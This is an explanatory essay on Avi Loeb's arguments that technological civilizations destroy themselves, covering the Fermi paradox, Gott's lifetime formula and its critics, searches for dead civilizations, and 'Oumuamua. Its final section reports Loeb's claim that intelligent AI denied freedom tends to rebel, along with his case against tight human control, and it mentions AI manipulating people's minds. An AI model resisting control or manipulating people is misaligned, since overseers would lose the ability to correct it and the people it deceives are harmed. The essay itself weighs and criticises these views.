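# Avi Loeb on self-destroying civilizations, the Fermi paradox and AI as a possible Great Filter

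## Why Loeb expects civilizations to destroy themselves, and how long he gives ours

Abraham (Avi) Loeb is an astrophysicist at Harvard University, where he chaired the astronomy department from 2011 to 2020. Outside his field, people know him mostly for suggesting that 'Oumuamua, an object from beyond the solar system that astronomers spotted in 2017, might be alien technology. He also thinks that technological civilizations tend to destroy themselves, and he gives ours a few centuries.

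### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

Loeb's view is one answer to a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in the middle of the last century: where is everybody? The Milky Way has had plenty of time to produce other civilizations, since most of its stars formed billions of years before the Sun. About a quarter of all stars have a habitable planet of roughly Earth's size, according to Loeb's 2018 Scientific American essay *How to Search for Dead Cosmic Civilizations*. Astronomers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy are sending detectable signals now. It multiplies factors such as how fast stars form, how many have planets, how often life and then technology arise, and how long a civilization goes on transmitting. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) points out that modest-looking values give a fair number of civilizations, and a single one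 could spread across the galaxy in a short time by astronomical standards. Yet nobody has found a signal or an artifact, and this mismatch is known as the Fermi paradox.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) connected the puzzle to our own future. He listed the steps from a suitable star system through self-copying molecules, single cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular animals and tool users to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. As far as anyone can see, nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed every step. At least one step must therefore be far harder than it looks, and Hanson called whatever makes the whole path so improbable the Great Filter.

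Humanity's prospects depend on where the hard step is. If it was the origin of complex cells, we got past it by luck two billion years ago and may have a long future. If it lies between our present stage and reaching the stars, nearly everyone who gets as far as we have goes no further, and we should expect the same. So the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects look. For that reason the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who weighs both locations in *Where Are They?* (2008), hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. *The Great Filter*, a review of the idea by Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), quotes his remark that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

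The same review describes a version of Hanson's scheme in which most of the filter is behind us. It assumes nine biological steps, each with about a 1% chance of happening in the time available, a 1% chance of the right star and planet, and a 1% chance that a civilization avoids destroying itself. These eleven factors multiply to 10⁻²², and the observable universe has about 10²² stars, so we would expect about one success. Self-destruction is one of eleven equal factors in that calculation, but Loeb gives it a much larger role. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Avi Loeb on 'Oumuamua, Aliens, Space Archeology, Great Filters, and Superstructures* (2021), the host Lucas Perry asked him where the most likely filters were. Loeb answered "I think it's self destruction" and called it the most serious one.

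### The argument from exponential growth

Loeb has two arguments for expecting civilizations to destroy themselves. The older one, in the 2018 Scientific American essay, starts from the claim that new technologies often appear at a rate proportional to what a society already knows. Knowledge then grows exponentially, slowly at first and then very fast. A civilization that reaches technological maturity will therefore acquire the means to destroy itself, through its weapons or its effect on the climate, within hundreds of years, a very short time compared with the billions of years of cosmic history. If such self-destruction is common, Loeb concludes, it could explain Fermi's paradox, and the galaxy should hold the relics of many dead societies.

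Exponential growth explains when the means of destruction arrive, but not whether anybody will use them, and the same growth also brings better medicine and ways off the planet. To argue that civilizations do destroy themselves, Loeb points to human behavior. At a conference in Washington he suggested that other civilizations may be short-lived "based on the way we behave", and added, as Live Science reported, "They think short term, and they produce self-inflicted wounds that eventually kill them." On the podcast he pointed to climate politics, where even governments that care about the problem cannot get industry to cooperate.

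That is a sample of one civilization, ours, which still exists. Loeb acknowledged the danger of reasoning this way later in the same podcast, when he warned that calculations of the likelihood of self-destruction very often assume creatures similar to us, "which may not be the case."

To account for the Great Filter on its own, self-destruction would also have to happen to almost every civilization before it spreads. If the galaxy had produced a million technological civilizations and 99% of them had killed themselves, ten thousand would be left. Loeb himself thinks that a civilization that gets into space could fill it with machines that copy themselves, so one such survivor might be enough to end the silence. Human shortsightedness makes it plausible that some civilizations destroy themselves, but it doesn't come close to showing that almost all of them do.

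The exponential growth is also open to doubt. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* looks for the dullest workable solution to the paradox and considers that technology may run into limits, which would restrict both what aliens build and how much they care to explore. In Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, Loeb himself extrapolates exponentially improving technology to a society that builds an artificial heaven, loses interest in the outside world and falls silent out of "technological prosperity and detachment". Both of his essays assume the same growth curve but differ in their guess about what people do with the results, which is a premise the 2018 argument needs and lacks.

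### The argument from our place in time

Loeb's other argument relies on probability rather than psychology. Harvard alumni asked him after a lecture how long he expected our technological civilization to survive, and he repeated his answer in a 2021 Scientific American article, *How Much Time Does Humanity Have Left?* A human life has tens of thousands of days, so a day picked at random will almost certainly fall in adulthood, and the chance that it is the first day after birth is tiny. We have had advanced technology for about a century. If the technological era were going to last for millions of years, we would be living through something like its first day. Loeb thinks we are more likely to be in its adulthood, and so will probably "survive a few centuries but not much longer." He writes that he realized how horrifying this forecast was only after he had said it in public.

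He credits the idea to J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton. Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, repeats Gott's story of how it came to him. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special. There was therefore a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of the Wall's existence, in which case it would stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott called this an application of the Copernican principle, the assumption that we do not observe the world from a privileged position, and published it in *Nature* in 1993.

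The formula takes three lines to derive. Let A be the age of a thing when somebody happens to look at it, and T its total lifespan. If the moment of looking is not special, the fraction A/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least Y more years when T is at least A + Y, in other words when A/T is no greater than A/(A + Y). So:

**chance of lasting at least Y more years = A / (A + Y)**

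Loeb does not show how he arrived at his "few centuries". The figures below come from putting his one century (A = 100) into Gott's formula, and are not his own.

| Further survival of the technological era | Chance |
|---|---|
| at least 33 years | 75% |
| at least 100 years | 50% |
| at least 300 years | 25% |
| at least 1,000 years | 9% |
| at least 1 million years | about 0.01% |

Gott usually quoted a 95% range, which leaves out 2.5% at each end and puts the remaining lifetime between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. For a century-old era, that means between 2.6 and 3,900 more years.

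"A few centuries" is a fair rough summary, though slightly optimistic, since the formula gives only even odds of one more century. "Not much longer" is too firm, because a one-in-eleven chance of another thousand years is not negligible. The method does support Loeb on the very long term, since it puts the odds of another three million years at about one in 30,000. His talk of adulthood can mislead, though, because on Gott's assumption we are no more likely to be in the middle tenth of the era than in the first tenth or the last. The assumption only makes it improbable that we are at the very beginning.

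Loeb has also used the formula in research, with a slightly different starting date. In *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal*, Siraj and Loeb (2021) took humans to have used radio for 132 years. They drew possible lifetimes from Gott's distribution and combined them with the timing of technology on Earth and the number of Earth-like planets. They estimated the chance that a given Sun-like star now hosts a broadcasting civilization at about one in a hundred million, roughly the age of human radio divided by the age of the Sun. On that basis they dismissed BLC1, a candidate signal from the direction of Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

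In a companion paper, *Intelligent Responses to Our Technological Signals*, Siraj and Loeb (2021) estimated when another civilization might answer our broadcasts. They found that even under the most favorable assumptions, we should not expect a reply until we have been transmitting for about 2,600 years. By Gott's formula, our radio era, now 132 years old, has about a 5% chance of lasting that long.

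### What exactly is running out

The formula's result depends on whose age is used. In his 1993 paper, Gott used the age of *Homo sapiens*, which he put at about 200,000 years. He predicted with 95% confidence that the species would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, for a total of roughly 0.2 to 8 million. By this calculation, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving another 3,900 years, whereas Loeb, who uses the age of the technological era, gives that era a 2.5% chance of lasting that long.

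The two results are compatible because they concern different things. People might go on living for a very long time after their machines have stopped, so Loeb's number is not a forecast of extinction, although the title of his essay asks about humanity. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman defend a related kind of inference in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026). They describe a general pattern in which counting yourself as a member of a wider group, such as the genus *Homo* or all mammals, gives a more optimistic forecast for that group.

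The estimate of "a few centuries" also leaves out the cause. Gott's formula would give the same century-old era the same odds whether it ended in war, an asteroid strike or a change too gradual for anyone to notice. Loeb therefore still needs the growth argument, despite its gap, to conclude that the era will end in self-destruction.

A civilization may also recover after it collapses. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates ten possible futures for a civilization over a thousand years, with collapses and recoveries, and measures the share of that time in which its technology is active. A society could spend much of a long life dormant or rebuilding, whereas Gott's formula treats a lifetime as one unbroken stretch.

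Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) argue in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* that, if intelligent life is common, the absence of contact implies that technological civilizations last at most about 5,000 years, even under their most optimistic scenario. That is near the top of the range for a century-old era. The agreement is only weak support, because they present their figure as an upper bound rather than a prediction, and the bound does not hold if intelligent life is rare.

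### Objections to the method

P. Buch objected almost immediately, in a letter to *Nature*, that Gott had skipped a step. Forecasting how long something will last from its age requires a prior, which is an initial view of how likely various lifespans are. The prior that seemed to yield Gott's rule gives equal weight to every scale of time, and its probabilities do not add up to one. Gott replied that this was the right prior for someone who knows nothing about the duration, and that the probabilities in the resulting forecast do add up to one. Caves accepted the reply but found a different mistake.

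At a random moment, we are more likely to come across a long-lived thing than a short-lived one, because it exists for longer. This raises the odds of a lifespan T in proportion to T. But the chance of finding the thing at a particular age is proportional to 1/T, so the two effects cancel. Learning a thing's age therefore rules out every lifespan shorter than that age and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

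If nothing favors short lifespans, the forecast depends on whatever else we know. Gott's rule gives a 50-year-old woman a one-in-two chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150. Nobody believes these odds, because everybody knows roughly how long people live. Loeb's example of the infant and the adult is persuasive because it relies on the same knowledge, which we don't have for civilizations.

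Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs from colleagues and picked out the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favor, that the dog would not reach twice its age. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reported that all six had died, and agreed with Gott about the random dog. The rule holds if you know only that something is in progress and not how old it is, but then it predicts nothing. This criticism applies to Loeb's forecast because it starts from a known age.

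Caves accepts Gott's rule in only one situation, writing that it is the best bet when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scales. Loeb has proposed such time scales for a technological civilization. In Scientific American's *Our Future in Space Will Echo Our Future on Earth*, he expects catastrophe from global nuclear war within tens or hundreds of years and from climate change within thousands. Anyone who trusts those guesses can get to "a few centuries" without Gott. If the guesses are set aside, no time scales remain, so Caves would allow Gott's rule, which gives a range from under three years to nearly four thousand.

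A similar dispute concerns the doomsday argument, which counts births instead of years. Brewer and colleagues use a figure of about 50 billion people born before anyone now alive. If N people will ever live, the chance of being any particular one is 1/N, so very large values of N lose some credibility. The statistician Radford Neal rejects the 1/N factor. One objection is that it leads some people to silly conclusions. For example, the last survivor of a calamity who applied it backward would infer that few humans had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues answer that every statistical method misleads the few people with freakish data, and that a real survivor would know a good deal about past populations anyway.

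Other critics say that a larger population gives each of us more chances to exist, which multiplies the odds by N and cancels the doomsday effect, much as Caves's correction cancels Gott's. The problem with this principle, called the self-indication assumption, is that it favors crowded universes before anyone has looked. Brewer and colleagues show the same problem in Neal's approach, where a prisoner who had never left her cell could conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They keep the 1/N factor but describe its effect as mild and say that strong evidence about the future could easily override it.

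Hanson keeps the Great Filter separate from arguments like Gott's, and wrote in 1998 that such arguments depend much more on auxiliary assumptions than his own conclusion that the filter is very large. Loeb mixes the two when he uses a Copernican estimate to answer a question about where the filter lies, so his answer also depends more on such assumptions.

### How Loeb qualifies the forecast

Perry asked Loeb whether this was the doomsday argument. "I would call it risk assessment," Loeb said. Once people recognize a danger, they can respond to it, and in the 2021 Scientific American essay he looks to wise public policy to reduce the risks of climate change, war and self-inflicted pandemics. But he isn't confident. He writes that humans are bad at coping with risks they have never faced before, and on the podcast he worried that we may not be intelligent enough to change course.

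Loeb also allows that humanity might be a statistical outlier, and thinks that settling other worlds would improve our odds of survival. At present, a single disaster on Earth could wipe us out. He compares scattered settlements to Gutenberg's printed Bibles, which protected the text because no single accident could destroy every copy.

In the essay, Loeb also suggests, more gloomily, that although individuals are unpredictable, their quirks may average out, making the fate of a whole civilization as regular as the decay of radioactive atoms. With records of enough dead civilizations, we could calculate our chances. This comparison is hard to reconcile with Gott's rule. Gott conceded to Buch that the rule does not apply to radioactive decay at a known rate, because an atom that has survived for an hour is no nearer its end than a new one. The records Loeb wants would therefore replace his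 estimate of a few centuries with a better one, which might be longer or shorter.

Intelligence may not help a species survive. Loeb told Perry that crocodiles will never build an atomic bomb or change the climate and could survive on some planet for billions of years, so "maybe the most common civilizations are the dumb ones." He makes the same point about crocodiles and microbes in another essay for Scientific American. We would hear nothing from a galaxy inhabited only by such species.

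Loeb hopes we will heed the warning, but his own argument gives reason to doubt that a warning is enough. If self-destruction stopped nearly every civilization before us, some of them presumably had astronomers who worked out the odds and gave the same warning, and it did not save them. Loeb puts more faith in evidence than in forecasts. He said on the podcast that one way to make people change their behavior is to find civilizations that failed to change theirs and perished.

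## How he proposes to find dead civilizations

Loeb wants astronomers to look for what dead civilizations left behind. Since the 1960s, most people searching for alien intelligence have listened for radio signals. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he compared this to a phone conversation, which needs somebody alive at the other end. A signal can outlive its sender by its travel time, which is at most about 100,000 years within the Milky Way, while a piece of equipment might drift for billions of years. In *Is Anybody Out There?*, Loeb calls the search for such remains "space archaeology".

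### Counting relics instead of signals

The last factor in the Drake equation is the length of time a civilization transmits, so one that broadcasts for a century and then dies is no longer counted, no matter how much hardware it leaves in space. In *A Fresh Approach to the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, Loeb objects that this misses the crucial possibility that most technological civilizations are already dead. Equipment they launched while alive can still reach us.

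His replacement for the equation is the calculation a swimmer might make about plastic bottles in the sea. To know how many you will bump into, you need to know how many float in each patch of water and how much water you cross. In space, the same reasoning gives:

**expected number of relics = relics per unit volume × volume searched**

Nobody knows the density of relics, but astronomers have estimated the density of objects like 'Oumuamua, whatever their origin. In *Interstellar Interlopers*, Do, Tucker and Tonry (2018) calculated how easily the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii could spot such objects. From its one detection, they inferred a density of about 0.2 per cubic astronomical unit (au, the distance from Earth to the Sun). A sphere with a radius of 1 au around the Sun has a volume of 4.19 cubic au, so it should contain about 0.8 of these objects at any moment.

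More objects pass through over time. Portegies Zwart, Torres and colleagues (2017), in *The origin of interstellar asteroidal objects like 1I/2017 U1 'Oumuamua*, expected 2 to 12 visits a year from a density about a third as high. All these numbers are uncertain because, by ordinary counting statistics, a single detection is compatible with a true density anywhere from a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times it.

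The comparison with bottles also makes the search look more promising than it is, because people throw away bottles by the billion. *The Interstellar Interlopers* (2022), a review of the field, estimates that there are 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 'Oumuamua-like bodies per star. Humanity has so far launched five probes on course to leave the solar system. If every star had sent out five, and they drifted at random, we would expect one to come within an au of the Sun every few trillion years at best, far longer than the universe has existed. Unlike a radio signal, which spreads across the galaxy, a dead probe has to pass close by to be noticed. The search has a fair chance only if some civilizations made objects in enormous numbers or aimed them at us.

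Loeb's formula still has unknowns like those in Drake's, because the density of relics depends on how often civilizations arise, how much each one launches and how long the objects last. Its advantage is that the makers no longer have to be alive. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Drake equation but achieves the same thing by redefining its last factor as the average lifetime of any technosignature, meaning any observable trace of technology.

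### Where he would look

Loeb would start nearby, with the Moon. It has no air to burn up small objects and no geological activity to bury them, so he describes it as a museum that is billions of years old. Objects survive much less well on Earth. Vidal and colleagues cite a study of whether an industrial civilization could have existed here before ours. According to that study, we would be unlikely to find artifacts more than four million years old.

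Alien equipment might also hit our atmosphere as an unusually fast meteor, and fragments of a large piece could survive. In 2021 Loeb founded the Galileo Project at Harvard to search for alien artifacts near Earth. In 2023 its members dragged a magnetic sled across the Pacific seabed near Papua New Guinea, where he believed an interstellar meteor had fallen in 2014. They recovered hundreds of tiny metallic spheres, and Loeb argued that the composition of some suggested they came from outside the solar system. Other scientists replied that the spheres resembled coal ash, and that a seismic signal he had used to locate the fall probably came from a truck.

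Jupiter's gravity can slow a passing interstellar object enough to keep it in the solar system, and Loeb also proposes searching these captured objects. He and his colleague Manasvi Lingam calculated that there should be thousands of them. A spacecraft could land on one, whereas 'Oumuamua was moving too fast for any existing rocket to catch.

In a 2018 Scientific American essay, Loeb lists three possible signs of dead civilizations around other stars: burnt-up planetary surfaces, abandoned megastructures, and atmospheres full of poisonous gas with no sign of life. He has since written that megastructures may be rare or non-existent because they are so hard to build. Vidal and colleagues describe seven small stars, picked from five million sources, that give off more infrared light than expected. Solar collectors partly enclosing a star would have this effect, but dust could too, and they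 think dust almost certainly explains the best-known candidate, the irregularly dimming Boyajian's star. They consider surface features much harder to detect than atmospheric gases, so polluted atmospheres are the most practical of Loeb's three targets.

### The pollution test

In *Detecting industrial pollution in the atmospheres of earth-like exoplanets*, Lin, Gonzalez Abad and Loeb (2014) asked whether the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) could detect industrial gases on another world. They chose tetrafluoromethane (CF₄) and trichlorofluoromethane (CCl₃F), which absorb infrared light strongly and which only industry produces in significant amounts.

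When a planet crosses in front of its star, a little starlight passes through its atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. An ordinary star is so much larger than an Earth-like planet that its light overwhelms this effect. Lin and colleagues therefore considered a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, which is about the size of Earth. They simulated the light JWST would collect, added random noise, and calculated how long it would take to detect each gas with high confidence. At ten times Earth's present level, detecting CCl₃F would take about 1.2 days of observation and CF₄ about 1.7 days. Detecting oxygen would take only about three hours, so they proposed looking for signs of ordinary life first and continuing to observe if they found any.

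CCl₃F lasts for about 55 years in Earth's atmosphere, while CF₄ has a half-life of about 50,000 years. Plenty of the short-lived gas would mean factories were still running or had stopped recently, but high levels of the long-lived gas alone could mean the polluters had died out. Lin and colleagues suggested that such a discovery might warn us about the risks of industrial pollution.

One of their own estimates fits badly with Loeb's forecast that civilizations last only a few centuries. At the rate CF₄ has been building up on Earth, it would take roughly a thousand years to reach ten times its present level, so such a civilization would be gone before then unless it polluted much faster than we do. The gas also fades within about 100,000 years, which is one part in 100,000 of the galaxy's history, so the test would miss nearly every civilization that died earlier.

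No one has yet been able to try it. By September 2026, astronomers had confirmed only one planet that crosses in front of a white dwarf, a gas giant, according to Lin and Daylan's *Detecting White Dwarf Exoplanets in the Roman Era* (2026). A search of 1,148 white dwarfs found no Earth-sized planet in the zone where water could be liquid, so at most 28% of white dwarfs have one. *The frequency of transiting planetary systems around polluted white dwarfs* (2024) cites a prediction that rocky planets in such orbits are extremely rare.

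Astronomers can instead study TRAPPIST-1e, a rocky planet orbiting a small, dim star. In *Detectability of Chlorofluorocarbons in the Atmospheres of Habitable M-dwarf Planets*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2022) calculated that JWST might detect Earth's level of CCl₃F and a related gas there in about 100 hours if instrument noise were very low. With five times as much noise, JWST could not detect even five times Earth's level, no matter how long it observed the planet.

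*JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) reports that interference from the star dominated the measurements in the first four crossings. A flat line fitted the planet's spectrum adequately, so the planet could be bare rock. Another team has about 130 hours of JWST time, described in *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025), to find out whether the planet has an Earth-like atmosphere.

### How long the evidence lasts

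Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James approached the subject independently of Loeb in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015). They took ways humanity could destroy itself, worked out what each would look like from another star, and estimated how long the evidence would last.

| Event | What astronomers might see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gamma-ray flash, glowing air, ozone loss | Up to 5 years |
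| Engineered plague | Gases from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Runaway nanomachines ("grey goo") | A planet covered in artificial dust | Over 1,000 years |
| Pollution of the atmosphere | Industrial gases | 10 to 100,000 years |
| Nuclear waste in the star | Unusual elements in the starlight | Over 100,000 years |
| Collisions between satellites | A ring of debris around the planet | Under 100,000 years |
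| Destruction of the whole planet | A disk of rubble around the star | Under 100,000 years |

Nuclear war is one of the dangers Loeb fears most and one of the hardest to detect from afar. If all of Earth's warheads exploded together, the flash would look as bright as a nearby gamma-ray burst only to an observer about 8 au away, closer to us than Saturn. An explosion visible from another star would need at least a billion times as much energy. Dust from the war would also hide some other evidence, and an asteroid impact could raise similar dust.

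None of the scenarios involves AI. The closest is grey goo, in which machines escape their makers' control and build copies of themselves from living matter, perhaps consuming a quarter of Earth's biomass within weeks. But these machines need no intelligence, and they leave a desert. An AI that displaced its makers might keep their industry running, so its planet could look inhabited from a distance.

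Stevens and colleagues also mention civilizations that have "surpassed (or succumbed to)" a technological Singularity, a point at which technology transforms society beyond recognition. They regard this as more a transformation than a death, and suggest that such a civilization might stop polluting. Its planet would then have long-lived gases without short-lived ones, as the planet of an extinct civilization would. A planet whose inhabitants had banned the gases would have the same mix. Most countries on Earth have banned the CFCs that damage the ozone layer.

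### 'Oumuamua and the search since

Loeb thinks astronomers may already have seen a relic in 'Oumuamua. On the podcast he said that its brightness changed by a factor of ten as it tumbled, which suggests a flat shape, and that before meeting the Sun it was almost at rest relative to the average motion of nearby stars. Only about one star in 500 moves so little. It also accelerated slightly away from the Sun, with no visible sign of the escaping gas or dust that pushes a comet. Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, showed that sunlight could cause this acceleration if the object was extremely thin. They allowed for an unknown natural process but also suggested a lightsail, a thin sheet pushed by sunlight, perhaps adrift as debris.

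Loeb counts six anomalies and argues that if each had a 1% chance, the odds of a familiar kind of object having all six would be one in a trillion. He multiplies the chances as if the anomalies were unrelated, but a thin shape would account for both the brightness changes and the push. The 1% figures are also assumptions, and even a correct result would show only that the object was unfamiliar. Some of the anomalies may be weaker than he says. *Research Programs Arising from 'Oumuamua Considered as an Alien Craft* (2021) puts the brightness change at about a factor of four, which implies a shape that is extreme "but not unprecedented".

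The lightsail idea has its own difficulties. *Observable tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects* (2022) points out that a tumbling sail should veer sideways and almost vanish when edge-on. Loeb also accepts that if 'Oumuamua was drifting at random, its discovery implies about a thousand trillion similar objects per star. He replies that far fewer would be needed if somebody had sent it here to investigate, but the plastic-bottle calculation would not apply to a targeted probe.

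Other scientists have proposed that 'Oumuamua was a kind of natural object nobody had seen before, such as an iceberg of hydrogen or nitrogen or an extremely light clump of dust. Loeb answers that the hydrogen would have evaporated on the way, that the galaxy couldn't supply enough nitrogen, and that the Sun's heat would have destroyed the dust. In *Nature* in 2023, Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed a simpler explanation, that 'Oumuamua was an ordinary icy body in which cosmic rays had split water molecules and left hydrogen trapped in the ice. As the Sun warmed the ice, the hydrogen escaped and pushed the object without forming a visible tail. Loeb and Thiem Hoang objected that the escaping gas would have cooled the surface and weakened the push.

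That dispute is about how strong the effect was, and the proposal avoids the exotic materials Loeb had criticized. Astronomers have found "dark comets" in our solar system, which accelerate without an obvious tail. Loeb is right that artificial objects can behave this way too. In 2020 Pan-STARRS detected an object that sunlight was pushing, and it turned out to be a rocket booster from 1966. Still, the evidence gives no good reason to prefer a lightsail to an unusual comet.

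A similar argument arose over 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object, discovered with a survey telescope in Chile in July 2025. Loeb suggested that it might be technological, partly because its path lay close to the plane of the planets' orbits. But he and his co-authors also wrote that it was most likely a natural comet. Unlike 'Oumuamua, it had an obvious cloud of gas and dust, and NASA concluded that it was a comet.

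Loeb's best proposal for settling such disputes is to photograph an interstellar object up close. He expects the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to find objects like 'Oumuamua anywhere from once a month to once every few years. With a year's notice, a spacecraft could meet one. His public role has grown. In July 2026, CBS News' *Harvard professor known for controversial alien theories* (2026) reported that he would lead a White House scientific advisory council on UFOs. The appointment gives him influence over how the government studies UFO sightings, but it is not evidence that any of them, or any interstellar object, is alien.

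### What a discovery could teach us

In a talk reported by Live Science, Loeb said he hopes a dead civilization could serve as a warning, which might teach us to avoid nuclear war and keep our planet habitable. People can respond to such a warning. Haqq-Misra and colleagues show that CFC levels fell after governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals, and estimate that without the agreement levels could have reached twice today's or more. But those governments knew what was causing the damage and how to stop it. We could learn something similar from a dead planet only if we could tell what had killed it, and we might not even be able to tell from a drifting machine whether its makers were dead.

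He is even more excited by the prospect of finding advanced technology, which he thinks could save us thousands or even billions of years of development. This hope is in some tension with the warning, because he also argues that rapid technological growth gives civilizations the means to destroy themselves.

Loeb also wants to use dead civilizations as data, and compares them to radioactive atoms. Physicists measure a half-life by starting with a known number of atoms and counting how many decay. If civilizations also died at a constant rate, ten known lifetimes would be enough to estimate the average to within about a third. But a relic might reveal only when its makers launched it, not when they arose or died out.

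The sample would also be badly biased. Stevens and colleagues estimate that traces of nuclear war last up to five years, while some pollution lasts 100,000 years. If nuclear war and pollution had each ended the same number of civilizations, astronomers might see 20,000 polluted planets for every bombed one and wrongly conclude that war was a minor danger. Civilizations that lasted longer would also have had more time to pollute and launch things, so astronomers would overestimate the average lifetime.

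A search could also miss civilizations that survived. In *Are Alien Civilizations Technologically Advanced?*, Loeb (2017) imagined a civilization intelligent enough to keep its technology inconspicuous to protect its biosphere. Our telescopes would not detect it, so a survey that found only the ruins of other civilizations would make self-destruction look more common than it is.

Nobody has yet confirmed a trace of any other civilization, living or dead. Stevens and colleagues note that a search could be useful even if it found nothing, because it would put an upper limit on the number of civilizations that have destroyed themselves nearby. But the search would have to be sensitive enough to detect their remains, and astronomers do not yet know whether TRAPPIST-1e has an atmosphere that a civilization could have polluted.

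## Where AI stands among the dangers he names

Loeb bases his ideas about what kills civilizations on the dangers he sees on Earth. AI was missing from his lists of dangers until the spring of 2023, when he put it first in *Frontiers of Science*, an essay about humanity's survival for The Debrief, a science and technology news site.

| Date | Where | Dangers he names |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Scientific American | Climate change; nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
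| January 2019 | Scientific American | Nuclear war; climate change |
| May 2021 | Scientific American | Climate change; war; self-inflicted pandemics |
| 2021 | Future of Life Institute podcast | Climate change; pandemics; extreme particle colliders; solar storms; asteroids |
| April 2023 | The Debrief | AI "beyond GPT-4"; pandemics worse than COVID-19; nuclear world war |

Lucas Perry, interviewing Loeb on the Future of Life Institute podcast, named AI, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as existential risks of this century, then asked how humanity should organize its response to alien life. Loeb talked about cooperation between nations and about COVID-19. The question was mainly about aliens, so his silence on AI means little. But Perry later asked about a scientific body to advise on existential risks, including technology that could wipe out life on Earth, and Loeb answered with pandemics,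 solar storms and asteroids.

He also discussed much stranger technology. He thought a particle collider that reached the Planck energy, far beyond anything physicists can build, might set the vacuum on fire, and that the fire would spread at the speed of light. He proposed a galactic treaty against such collisions, while admitting that there is no evidence for the effect.

When Loeb himself mentioned AI, he described it as a helper. He suggested simulating a society of many people, including their emotions and randomness, to test which moral rules kept it stable. AI might one day run such a simulation. Perry objected that somebody would still have to decide what counted as success. Loeb chose the longevity of the species and put happiness second, so rules that produced a very stable but very unpleasant society could count as successful. Later that year, in *Our Future May Be Better with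 AI-Scientists* (2021), he looked forward to AI that explores data without human prejudice.

His attention shifted to AI in March 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Over the next seven weeks he published seven essays with AI or GPT-4 in the title, according to his own list, *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb*. The survival essay dates from the same weeks. It lists AI first among its dangers, but that may not mean he considers AI the greatest one. The essay no longer includes climate change, and the three dangers that remain were all in the news. A year later he titled another essay "Our Biggest Existential Threat is Superficiality". He was still writing about AI in February 2025, when he published "The Existential Risk from Polyamory of Artificial General Intelligence".

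### How AI would do the damage

In *Is AI Alignment Research Akin to “Helicopter Parenting”?*, written for The Debrief in the same week as the survival essay, Loeb describes an AI that turns against people. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Loeb accepts that systems with other goals might threaten humanity's existence. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we use a machine too fast for us to interfere with once it has started, we had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we really want.

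Wiener's machine does harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction, and it needs no feelings about its makers. Loeb is concerned instead with how humans treat sentient AI. He compares trying to dominate it to refusing to let go of a grown child, and says that "when freedom is suppressed, intelligent systems tend to rebel." If relations became hateful enough, he writes, they could be a Great Filter that explains Fermi's paradox by cutting short the time that humans and AI live together. He presents this as something to avoid, not as a prediction, and the filter he names is the bad relationship rather than AI itself.

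The difference matters because the two dangers call for opposite precautions. If Wiener is right, people should keep tight control of a machine until they are sure of its goals. If Loeb is right, that control may provoke the disaster. His evidence is human history, but humans inherited their dislike of subjection from ancestors who benefited from that dislike. A machine need not share it, although one that learned from human writing might imitate it.

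Loeb also argues from GPT-4's size that we should treat its successors with the respect we extend to other people. He says the model has about 100 trillion connections, within a factor of six of the number of synapses in a human brain. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size when it released GPT-4, and even if it had, we could not infer from the number of connections whether a system wants to be free. Freedom also would not help if the machine had the wrong goal to begin with.

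By 2025 Loeb was playing down the idea of AI acting alone. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the main problem was that AI systems would "drive people to do crazy stuff", more than that they would bring calamity by themselves. They would manipulate our minds "in ways that will make us the robots", according to a quote in Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Warns Against Overuse of AI and Social Media*. The conversation probably took place that October, when Loeb published an essay with Rogan's show in its title.

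On this view AI makes the older dangers worse, since people it drove to violence would presumably use weapons that already exist. It could also provide the motive that Loeb's 2018 argument lacks. But he has offered no evidence that manipulation by machines could lead even our own civilization to destroy itself, let alone nearly every other. Astronomers on another planet could not distinguish a nuclear war provoked by AI from any other nuclear war.

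Loeb worried about what technology does to the mind well before he worried about AI. In January 2022 he published the essay "Virtual Realities May Solve Fermi's Paradox About Extraterrestrials". In his 2023 essay on survival, he compares technology to cigarettes because its addictive nature might dramatically shorten our civilization's life. He also criticizes people who put on virtual-reality goggles to feel good while ignoring the physical world.

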